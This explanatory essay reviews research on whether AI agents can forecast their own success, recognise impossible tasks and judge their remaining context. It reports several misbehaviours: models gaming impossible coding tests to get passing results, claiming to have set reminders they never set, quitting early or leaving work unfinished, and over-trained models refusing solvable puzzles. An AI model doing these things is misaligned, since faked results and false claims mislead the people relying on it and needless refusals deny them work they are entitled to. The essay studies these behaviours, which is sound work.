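Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. Its agents succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its reviewers gave the finished work an average 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the work began averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from task to task.

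For all three models, the estimates made before the work were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than the ordinary estimates made after it, even though the later reviewer could see the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was getting an exact technical name wrong without looking it up. The agent that saw the patch thought its logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

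The example fits the explanation, but the pattern may be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. All three point the same way, but this is only weak support, since three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight.

The estimates made partway through a run matter most for an agent deciding whether to stop early. Kaddour and colleagues describe the models as getting "cold feet", because their confidence usually fell as the work went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell in 97% of runs, and by the three-quarter mark the average estimate was below the true success rate. The drop did not help predict failure, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more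 in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones.

The two studies found opposite trends, with Sonnet models gaining confidence during a task and Opus 4.5 losing it. Differences in the questions probably explain some of this. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent how likely it was to finish the job, while the observer in the second study had to judge whether the approach was sound and check for signs of confusion, which invites doubt. In both studies, however, the Claude models' late estimates separated successes from failures less well than their early ones, so seeing more of the work doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the outcome.

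*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) offers a possible reason. Hathidara rewarded small Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, for stating accurate chances of success at each step of a task. Training made the smaller model much better calibrated. It could then identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. An agent that doubts it will succeed may therefore be right that the task is hard without having detected a problem in its current attempt. In two of the three test environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence did. So a forecast made mid-task may partly reflect how long the task has been running. Larger models may behave differently.

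### Asking for bugs

For the last row of the table, the question required the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate, which lowered the averages by 12 to 15 points. One fix that failed was a one-line change that added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

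Taking ten points off every forecast improves any overconfident forecaster, so lower estimates alone don't show better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12). A standard statistical correction to the original estimates gave better calibration than the bug search did. With the other two models, the search seems to have found real faults, since the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. But these differences aren't statistically significant either, and the search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

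The same model can rate the same patch much lower because someone phrased the question differently. A shift this large is a reason for caution when reading a model's statements about its own work.

### Knowledge of itself, or of what looks hard

A model can be good at telling which questions it will answer correctly without knowing anything about itself. It may only have learned which questions are hard in general, a worry Kadavath and colleagues raised in a footnote.

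The contract experiment can't settle whether models can predict their own success. The researchers drew the solvable problems from a set every model had solved and the unsolvable ones from a set every model had failed. A model could therefore have made perfect choices just by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general.

Another approach is to watch what a model does instead of asking it about itself. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. The experimenters already know which questions the model gets right alone, so they can check whether it keeps those and passes on the others. The best result was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means the model's choices are unrelated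 to what it knows and 1 means it sorts the questions perfectly.

Part of even that score could come from surface cues in the question. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, played the same game with 17 models and controlled statistically for topic, length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. Many models still showed some sign of using knowledge of their own confidence, and newer models showed more. But the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. The models often relied on outside cues of difficulty instead. Some also tended not to pass a question on even when the teammate had a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may come from their training.

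If a model has private knowledge of its abilities, it should predict its own results better than another model can. The evidence is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability and found that each was somewhat better at predicting itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. A Qwen model and a Llama model trained to make these predictions were about equally good at judging, from an exam question alone, whether either of them would get it right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looked at behaviour instead of success and found that other models' answers predicted what a model would do at least as well as the model's own answers did.

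Models seem to have some knowledge of their own abilities, but much of what looks like self-knowledge is a general sense of which tasks are difficult. That sense can still be useful, because many tasks that look hard are hard. But when a model relies on this sense, "this is beyond me" means little more than "this looks difficult", and a user could get the same opinion from a different model. The opinion is also likely to be least reliable for a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't, since most of the text it learned from was written before it existed.

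### Whether rare pessimism is reliable

These models usually overestimate their chances of success. A rare prediction of failure, such as "I can't do this", may therefore seem trustworthy because it goes against that bias.

Overconfidence on average doesn't show that a model's rare predictions of failure can be trusted. For that, its low forecasts would have to fall mainly on tasks it would fail. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 tasks. It gives itself a 90% chance on 95 of them and a 10% chance on the other five, which it picks at random. It is rarely pessimistic, and its average forecast of 86% is far too high, but on average it would still complete three of the five tasks to which it gave a 10% chance.

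Models can also be too pessimistic. In the question game, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on more questions than they should have. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates at the three-quarter mark were too pessimistic on average and barely better than guessing.

A low estimate points to failure only if low estimates are more common among failed tasks than among successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that, across all models and methods, 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The paper doesn't give the matching share for failed tasks, but it is at most 38%, because 62% of the estimates for those tasks were at 70% or above. Low estimates would be useful evidence of failure if that share were 38%, about three and a half times the share for successful tasks, but worthless if it were 11%.

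The contract experiment supports the conclusion better. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept about half of its contracts, half of all the contracts were solvable, and it made money. The contracts it declined must therefore have contained more unsolvable problems than solvable ones. In the earlier example with 100 contracts, 35 of the 50 that the model declined would have ended in failure, but it would have completed the other 15. The experiment also left out every problem that some models could solve and others couldn't, and these are presumably the hardest to judge.

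To show that rare pessimism is reliable, a study would have to make the agent continue after every low estimate and compare its success rate on those tasks with its rate on the rest. It would need many tasks, because a model that gives a low estimate 5% of the time would give only about five in 100 tasks. Even if the model failed all five, its true success rate on such tasks could still be 40%, since a model with that rate would fail five in a row about 8% of the time. The study would also have to include unprompted remarks, since the percentages in these experiments were all answers to a direct question.

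## Whether models recognise tasks that cannot be done

An infeasible task is one that nobody could complete with the given information and tools. "This task has no solution" is a claim about the task and is true or false whichever model makes it, whereas "I cannot solve this" is a forecast about one model.

Anyone can check a claim of infeasibility without running the model. Sometimes logic is enough. For example, nobody can make 9 from 2, 4 and 6 by adding, subtracting and multiplying, because those operations only produce even numbers from even numbers. When the obstacle is a missing tool, it is enough to read the list of available tools. An agent whose only tools are a clock and a calculator can't send an email.

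No such argument can establish "I cannot solve this." One success refutes the claim, but failures only make it more likely, since the next attempt may work. A model is bound to fail at a task that has no solution, but its failure doesn't show that the task has none, because another model may solve it easily.

Tasks that cannot be done are a clear test of whether a model recognises its limits, because the experimenter knows in advance that every attempt will fail. A model that carries on without comment has failed to recognise a real limit, however capable it is.

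### Plans that don't exist

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving balls with a robot's two grippers, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and finding hospital beds. The models read each problem in ordinary English, while software used a formal version to check every action and establish whether any plan existed. The researchers made problems unsolvable by changing a detail, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that would have to loop back on itself.

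In some runs the model wrote out a whole plan, and in others it acted step by step through tools. Both sets of instructions explained how to declare a problem unsolvable. The 36 combinations of model and method produced 360 attempts at unsolvable problems and 1,440 at solvable ones.

The models recognised an unsolvable problem in 32 of the 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly called a solvable problem unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts. They rarely called a problem unsolvable, but were nearly always right when they did. How far to trust such a claim in other settings also depends on how common impossible tasks are there.

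Even 8.9% overstates how well the models generally recognised impossible problems. When they wrote whole plans, 13 of their 22 detections came from a single problem, in which the robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. They recognised that problem in 13 of 24 attempts, but the other nine problems in only 9 of 216 attempts, about 4%. The gripper problem may have been easier to recognise because its first useful action is already impossible, though one problem is weak evidence for this. In contrast, a missing truck blocks only the last leg of a delivery, and a looping tower looks fine if each pair of blocks is checked separately.

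The models made almost no false claims, but that doesn't show good judgement either. Going by the success rates in the paper, they failed about 970 of the 1,440 attempts at solvable problems. The whole-plan format allowed only two answers, a plan or a declaration that none existed. A model could not answer that it had failed to find a plan but had no reason to think none existed. The study therefore measures when models say a problem has no solution, and reveals very little about when they would say they cannot solve it.

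The step-by-step runs also ended as soon as an agent tried an action whose conditions weren't met. About nine in ten of the runs in which an agent failed to recognise an unsolvable problem ended this way. In ordinary use, the agent would get an error message and could draw a conclusion from it. When a second call to the same model reviewed each action before it took effect, the agents recognised none of the unsolvable problems.

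All four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. The researchers chose them because they don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning may help, but in an earlier result that the researchers cite, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 infeasible tasks of four types. How often a model refused a task depended heavily on the task's type.

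| What made the task infeasible | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Missing information | 6% | 65% | 19% |
| A missing tool | 2% | 75% | 16% |
| A missing image or video | 11% | 89% | 53% |

Every model did fairly well on contradictions, which Sun and colleagues describe as explicit in the instructions. In the planning study, a looping tower is also a contradiction, but the model had to work out the consequences of a change to find it. This difference may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. When information or a tool is missing, the prompt contains no odd sentence to react to, so the model has to notice what is absent.

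The higher refusal rates don't seem to come from a general readiness to refuse. The same models gave up on at most 2% of 300 other tasks, in which a tool returned an error but a substitute was available.

### Taking the tools away

For an agent, a missing tool is probably the most common of these obstacles. To produce many such cases, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three strong models on existing agent tasks and then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave 1,036 tasks that should have become infeasible.

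Two people checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% could not be done. In most of the exceptions, another tool could do the missing tool's job. In one, the dictionary was gone but an encyclopaedia and a search engine remained, so it can take some thought to tell from a list of tools whether a task can be done.

The instructions told each model to judge first whether the task was feasible and, if a tool was missing, to reply only with "STOP" and the reason. They also forbade workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. Here are five of the nine models, with averages over four collections of tasks:

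| Model | Feasible tasks completed | Infeasible tasks it went on with | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Doing tasks well and recognising impossible ones are different skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the feasible tasks than any other model tested, but continued with more than half of the infeasible ones.

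Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 is better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. But the two models that stopped most often on infeasible tasks also completed the fewest feasible ones, as we would expect if they were quicker to stop on every task. The paper doesn't report how often models stopped on feasible tasks, so it can't rule out this explanation.

The nine models used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped. Stopping may save less than this suggests, because the figures compare different tasks, and those a model recognises as infeasible may be short anyway. The figures also don't account for what the user loses when a model mistakenly stops on a task it could have finished.

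Some of the models that "went on" may have done less harm than the label suggests. The researchers examined 100 such cases by hand, and in 91 the model answered directly without using the required tools. That broke the instructions, but a correct answer from memory would still serve most users. The researchers also counted correct answers of this kind and took them as a sign that models had memorised the tasks. But those counts can't be right, because for every model they equal the total number of infeasible tasks it went on with, and the token figures treat those same runs as failures.

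Splitting the job between two models greatly reduced how often they went ahead with infeasible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of them when working alone, but with only 2.6% when it planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the abilities a task needs before work begins, which reveals any that are missing. That is plausible, but they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that answered "STOP" to everything would have scored 0%.

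A bare stop is also less useful than one with the right reason, because some obstacles are easy to remove. In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, Unlu (2026) wrote 32 requests in sets of four. One set gives the model a table of gross and net revenue for three quarters:

- A request for the net revenue in the second quarter needs only an answer.
- If the request leaves out the word "net", the model should ask which figure the user wants.
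- If the user wants a change to the spreadsheet, the model should ask for access.
- A request for fourth-quarter revenue, using only the table, is one to decline.

By default, the model went ahead with 10 of the 24 blocked requests and declined none of the eight answerable ones. When the prompt listed the four possible responses, it went ahead with only two of the blocked requests. When it also had to state its confidence as a number, it went ahead with none, but it often declined outright where asking a question or requesting access would have solved the problem. This evidence is weak because Unlu tested one unnamed model and the correct responses were present in the same session. If the effect is real, some failures to say that a request is blocked occur because the prompt doesn't offer the model an alternative to going ahead.

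### Puzzles that are possible but too hard

Tasks that have a solution the model can't find are harder to study, because researchers must first measure the model's ability. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They varied the difficulty by using sets of three to eight numbers.

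A puzzle counted as beyond the model's ability if the model answered it correctly in at most half of several attempts. This standard is loose, because a model that solves a puzzle 40% of the time will probably succeed within a few attempts. Checking a Countdown answer takes seconds, so a user could let the model try again. Many of the puzzles classed as beyond the model's ability would not exceed a capacity limit as defined earlier.

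When they were not invited to admit ignorance, four of the five models tested never declined to answer, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, showed signs of doubt in under 1% of cases. An explicit invitation helped some of the models, but on the hardest puzzles over 80% of the futile attempts still went ahead. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept answering despite the invitation.

Guan and colleagues also examined when one model, Qwen3-32B, declined to answer. It answered puzzles beyond its ability in 20% of cases and declined puzzles within its ability in 3.4%. Both errors became more common as the puzzles got harder, which is where a user would most want a warning. At the easiest level, the model declined all the puzzles it could not solve and none that it could. At the hardest, it declined only about 30% of the puzzles it could not solve, but also declined 10% of those it could.

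The "never" for untrained models needs some caution, because elsewhere in the same paper untrained Qwen3-8B declines 13.9% of Countdown puzzles and untrained Qwen3-14B declines 7.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the wording of the prompts.

### Training a model to give up

The researchers then trained the two smaller Qwen models to stop when they were making no progress. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, the same stakes as in the contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues. With these rewards, a model scores best on average by declining every puzzle it has a less than 50% chance of getting right. A user who can check answers without effort would want it to decline far less often.

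A model that hardly ever declines has little chance to learn that declining earns a higher reward (0) than a wrong answer. To address this, the researchers took failed attempts, replaced the wrong answer with an apology and a summary of progress, and added the results to the training data with a reward of 0. They call the whole method CaRL. The table compares it with two other ways of training Qwen3-8B. All three methods used only Countdown puzzles for training, so Sudoku tests whether what the models learned applies to a different puzzle.

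| Qwen3-8B | Countdown solved | Countdown declined | Sudoku solved | Sudoku declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.1% | 0.3% | 43.3% | 13.1% |
| Imitating correct answers and refusals | 59.1% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 46.3% | 36.6% |

When only correct answers earned a reward, refusals on Countdown almost disappeared. Training by imitation instead led the model to decline 95% of Sudoku puzzles. It solved none, though it had solved nearly half before training, so its "I can't" was a very poor guide to its ability.

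CaRL did much better, and it mostly replaced wrong answers with refusals. On Countdown, the share of unsolved puzzles that got a wrong answer instead of a refusal fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B.

Qwen3-14B solved 50.8% of the Sudokus before training and 44.9% after it, while its refusals rose from 18.6% to 38.9%. If refusals account for the whole loss, more than a quarter of the extra ones replaced a correct answer. The training may also have limited the smaller model's gain on Countdown, since training it for correct answers alone raised its score three points higher. Qwen3-8B lost 0.8 points on a mathematics competition and 1.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses became 16% and 25% shorter.

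One of the paper's examples shows how easily the two claims run together. The numbers were 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, and the target was 151. The untrained model kept presenting wrong expressions as final. The trained model apologised that it couldn't solve the problem and reported that, after extensive exploration, it had found no valid expression. A reader might well conclude that none exists, but one does:

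(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68) = 155 − 4 = 151

The trained model correctly reported its own failure, but its wording implied, without stating, something false about the puzzle. A model with a tool for running code could have settled the matter by running a search instead of guessing. There are 8! orders for the numbers, 429 ways to place the brackets and 4⁷ choices of operations, which makes at most about 283 billion expressions. Many are duplicates, so a well-written program can check them all.

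### Promises without the means to keep them

Most of these experiments gave the model instructions for declining. Ordinary users don't give such instructions, and they often ask for things that depend on software the model has little information about. For example, a chatbot may promise to remind someone tomorrow, but it will usually not run again until that person writes to it.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and emailed summaries. The models had no tools and were given no description of what they could do. They failed in 45.9% of responses: in 37.2% they promised something they had no means to deliver, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done it already, for example by saying they had set a reminder. They declined openly in 41.2% of responses,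 so they often recognised the limit, but not reliably. They failed most often, at 82%, on requests to remember something for next time.

The exact failure rate is uncertain, partly because an automatic checker labelled the responses and sometimes mistook a refusal or a question for a promise. After removing the likely false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more. They also wrote roughly half of the requests themselves from templates. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the rate was 26.2%.

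The newer and much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases and never claimed to have done something it hadn't. It also judged its own replies, but that would not easily explain so wide a gap. This kind of failure to mention limits may therefore be becoming less common in the best models, but it persists in the many products built on small ones.

Telling the small models facts about their situation, such as that they run only when the user sends a message, cut their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, so some of the false promises came from missing information about the software. The same kind of description made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool. In that setting, stricter instructions that forbade any promise without a matching tool call reduced failures slightly, but the share of doable requests that the models declined rose by 8.8 percentage points, with some models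 refusing to set reminders they could have set.

A model can also fake success on a task it can't do honestly. Anthropic gives its models impossible coding problems and records how often they "hack" them by getting a passing result without solving the problem. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, that model did so in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when instructed not to cheat. For the earlier Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

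These rates don't measure recognition directly. A model may cheat because it has recognised that no honest solution exists, and a model that doesn't cheat may submit code that fails. But an instruction about cheating changed the result, even though it gives a model no information about whether a problem is solvable. So what a model reports depends, at least some of the time, on more than what it has recognised.

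Models often fail to mention real limits. In these tests, they rarely claimed a false one unless training or instructions had pushed them towards refusing. An agent starting a job without objecting is therefore little evidence that the job can be done. But nearly all of these tasks were short, and the longest runs in the tool study had ten turns. False claims could be more common when an agent is hundreds of steps into a job, because the length of its history may prompt it to stop.

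## Misjudging how much room is left

A long history seemed to prompt one model to stop early. In September 2025, Cognition reported on rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the context window filled up, the model began to summarize its progress unprompted and became quicker to settle on a fix and end the task. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. The company calls this behavior "context anxiety", though the name doesn't imply that the model feels anxious.

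Whether a job will fit depends on how many tokens the rest of it needs and how many are left. Suppose an agent needs 40,000 more tokens and has 60,000. It will wrongly conclude that the job doesn't fit if it estimates the need at 70,000 or the room at 30,000. Cognition found the second error in Sonnet 4.5, which consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and stated these wrong estimates very precisely. An exact figure in such a statement is therefore no sign that it came from an actual token count.

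### A window the model could not fill

Cognition first told the model at the start of the conversation not to wrap up. That wasn't enough, so the company put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It then switched on Sonnet 4.5's one-million-token window, a beta feature, but had its own software cap usage at 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

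Here is how the two set-ups would compare after 150,000 tokens of work:

| | Standard window | Larger window, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the window | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens Devin could use | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens actually left | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens left, judging by the window | 50,000 | 850,000 |

The two columns have the same real limit and the same length of history, and differ only in the apparent limit. If the behaviour changed, the shortcuts must have depended on the model's "belief" about the limit, meaning whatever information about the window was shaping its output. The observation also counts against the simpler idea that a long history makes a model stop regardless of what it has been told about its window.

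The trick replaced the model's underestimate of the remaining room with a much larger overestimate. Cognition could tolerate this error because its own software compacts the history. Without compaction, a model whose estimate is 850,000 tokens when only 50,000 remain may well be cut off in the middle of an edit, so some tidying up near a real limit is sensible.

Cognition gives no success rates and doesn't say how many sessions it compared. Turning on the beta may also have changed more than the apparent window. This company's description of one model in one product is good evidence that the two limits can differ, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do.

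Sonnet 4.5 also used some of its room to prepare for running out. It wrote more notes and summaries near the end of its window and when the window was short, and in some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. It ran many tool calls in parallel early on and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition took this as a sign that training had made the model sensitive to how much text its tool calls would produce.

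### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic met the same problem with the same model. In a post about agents that build whole applications, an engineer at Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was too strong for compaction alone to fix. Compaction frees up most of the window, so a model that responded only to the real room left should have carried on. The engineer's explanation is that an agent with a summarized history still lacks a clean slate. The solution was to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with handoff notes, which cost extra tokens and time. (Fresh starts also help with the loss of coherence that sets in as a window fills, so their success isn't purely a cure for anxiety.)

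Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the engineer used, mostly did not wrap up early. The engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early as an example of why developers should keep questioning the assumptions built into their software, since these can become outdated as models improve.

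In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers whose software compacts the history should say so in the prompt and tell Claude not to "stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". Otherwise, Anthropic warned, Claude might try to wrap up as it approached the limit. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still contains the same sample prompt word for word, although Sonnet 4.5 is now deprecated. It lists Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as models that can track their remaining context, but not the larger Opus and Fable models.

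Even so, the habit has turned up in a Fable model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in which the model, deep into a very long session, suggests starting a new one, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown where they can, and otherwise to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining". For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends a longer prompt about finishing the job, which includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long."

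These pages suggest that the problem became rarer between 2025 and 2026 but didn't disappear. They give no rates, though, and a company may keep an instruction in its guide long after most users need it. The detail about countdowns is the most informative, because a countdown gives the model the correct figure for the room left. A model that sees this figure and still proposes to stop with ample room can't be underestimating the room as Sonnet 4.5 did. It may be overestimating what the job needs, or a falling number may make closing remarks more likely.

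### Counting worried remarks

The first systematic study of context anxiety examined the other quantity, the tokens a job needs. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It claims that models sometimes fail at puzzles they could solve because they wrongly judge that the solution won't fit.

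Each model got 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from two to 12 disks. After some technical failures, 1,585 attempts remained. The models were told to reason first and then list every move on its own line without commentary, so a program or a description of the pattern didn't count as a solution. The prompt did not mention any token limit, so a model that took one into account had to guess where it was.

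Igbinedion and colleagues used other language models as judges to check the reasoning for remarks that the final answer would be too long, impractical or impossible to write out. They instructed the judges to ignore remarks that the puzzle was merely difficult. They call a failure "anxiety-driven" if the reasoning contains worry about writing out the answer, and "capability-driven" otherwise.

Those names imply more than the method measures. The judges are instructed to look for remarks, but not to check whether the model then gave up. A model could remark on the length, write out the moves anyway and make a mistake. A remark that listing everything would be impractical also counts, though it may reflect a preference for short answers more than a belief about a limit.

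The judge models were only moderately reliable. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning texts, and the researchers compared their consensus with the verdict of a panel of six judge models. The panel reported worry in 21.2% of the texts where the people saw none, and missed it in 20.0% of the texts where the people saw it. The people also often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

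| Model | Puzzles solved | Share of failures with stated worry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 74% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5.1% |

The paper concludes that all these models show some context anxiety. That is doubtful for the bottom three, because judges who wrongly flag it about one time in five could produce similar figures for models that have none. The figures for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 are much too high for such errors to explain.

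Worry doesn't seem to be the main thing keeping these models from solving the puzzles. About 23% of all Sonnet 3.7's attempts were failures with stated worry. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such failures, yet it solved only four percentage points more of the puzzles, so ordinary failures seem to have replaced most of the worried ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever worried and solved the fewest puzzles of all. The models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons aren't decisive.

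Sonnet 4.5 showed less concern about length than most models in the Hanoi study, even though the term "context anxiety" was coined for its behavior. Cognition observed that behavior in long sessions as the context window filled up, whereas every attempt in the Hanoi study was a single reply in an almost empty window. Expressing concern that an answer will be too long and wrapping up near the end of a window are related, but a model can do one without the other.

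### Some of the worry was correct

Igbinedion and colleagues define context anxiety as worry about the limit when the model has enough tokens, and say that all their puzzles fit within the limit. By their own figures, one size, 12 disks, does not fit for the Claude models, whose replies were capped at 64,000 tokens. A move in the required format takes these models about 25 tokens, so the 4,095 moves would take about 102,000, and a Claude model that said the list was too long to write out was right.

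For the other models, a move takes about 13 tokens, so the 12-disk list needs about 53,000. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 had a cap of 60,000 tokens. If reasoning counts towards the cap, that leaves fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning, so doubt about whether the full list would fit could be reasonable.

Many of the failures in which Sonnet 3.7 expressed worry may come from these puzzles. According to the paper, it refused nearly all of the hardest ones. It solved none of the 12-disk puzzles, which made up about 35% of its failures. If it expressed worry on nearly all of those puzzles, then it was accurately reporting a budget limit in almost half of its "anxiety-driven" failures.

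The paper's accuracy figures also call for some caution. It reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which should be impossible if the list needs 102,000 tokens. A 2% score is also impossible on 30 puzzles, since one success would be 3.3%. The broad pattern of accuracy falling and worry rising with the number of disks doesn't depend on these details.

### Can a 24% error explain it?

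Igbinedion and colleagues think worry comes from overestimating the number of tokens a solution needs. To test this they calculated, for each attempt,

T = estimated tokens ÷ actual tokens

A value of 1 is exactly right, and anything higher is an overestimate. They set the most extreme 1% of values at each end to the cut-off so that a few wild guesses wouldn't dominate the average. On average, estimates were about 24% too high when the model stated worry and 19% too low when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. The paper describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a model expects a long answer, concludes that it won't fit and stops before making a genuine attempt.

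The estimates can't show this because the researchers asked for them after the model had finished, by showing it its own solution and asking how many tokens the final answer contained. That requires counting existing text, while the decision to give up depends on a forecast of text the model hasn't written yet. Cause and effect could even be reversed. A model that gives up leaves a short answer, so if models tend to overcount short texts and undercount long ones, giving up would produce the overestimates.

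The error is also too small to make a model wrongly conclude that a ten-disk solution doesn't fit. That solution takes a Claude model about 25,600 tokens, and overestimating it by 24% gives 31,700, half of the 64,000 available. To conclude that it doesn't fit, the model would have to estimate the solution at 2.5 times its true length, or ten times at eight disks. A 24% error can cause this mistake only when the answer fills more than about four fifths of the space, as the 12-disk list does for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.

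The average could hide much larger errors in some attempts. Or the models may have assumed a cap far below the real one, since nobody had told them what it was. That would be the mistake Cognition observed, but the study didn't ask the models how much room they thought they had.

### What went along with worry

Larger puzzles produce both more worry and more failures, so a simple comparison of worried and unworried attempts would be misleading. The researchers used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of several factors at once:

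solved = α + β × worry + model effect + size effect + error

Here "solved" is 1 or 0, and "worry" is the judges' rating. The model effect accounts for some models being better at the puzzle overall, and the size effect accounts for the difficulty of each number of disks. β is the remaining difference in accuracy between attempts with and without stated worry. The estimate is −0.153, so accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower with stated worry, give or take about five points.

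The researchers ran the same calculation on the length of the 1,007 correct responses. Those that stated worry were 2,323 tokens (about 54%) longer. The researchers interpret this as a second drawback of worry, since a model that states worry is less efficient even when it succeeds.

Hanoi suits this kind of analysis because two ten-disk puzzles differ only in how the pegs are labelled and which ones the stack moves between. So at any given size, the puzzle is no harder when the model expresses worry than when it doesn't. But the attempts themselves differ. If a model uses the three-line recursive method on one attempt and tracks the position of every disk by hand on another, the second will produce more text, more slips and more occasions to remark on the length. Expressed worry would then correlate with lower accuracy and longer responses without causing either.

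The longer responses fit this alternative well. All correct answers for a given number of disks contain roughly the same list of moves, so most of the extra tokens must be in the reasoning. The paper also reports that failed attempts used more tokens when the model expressed worry than when it didn't. This is hard to reconcile with models stopping before they make a genuine attempt, although larger puzzles may explain the difference.

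In a second set of puzzles, the models had to find the shortest route through 5×5 to 12×12 grids with blocked squares. Accuracy was again lower when the reasoning contained worry. But correct responses that contained worry were shorter than those that didn't, which is the opposite of the Hanoi result, even though the paper describes the two patterns as the same.

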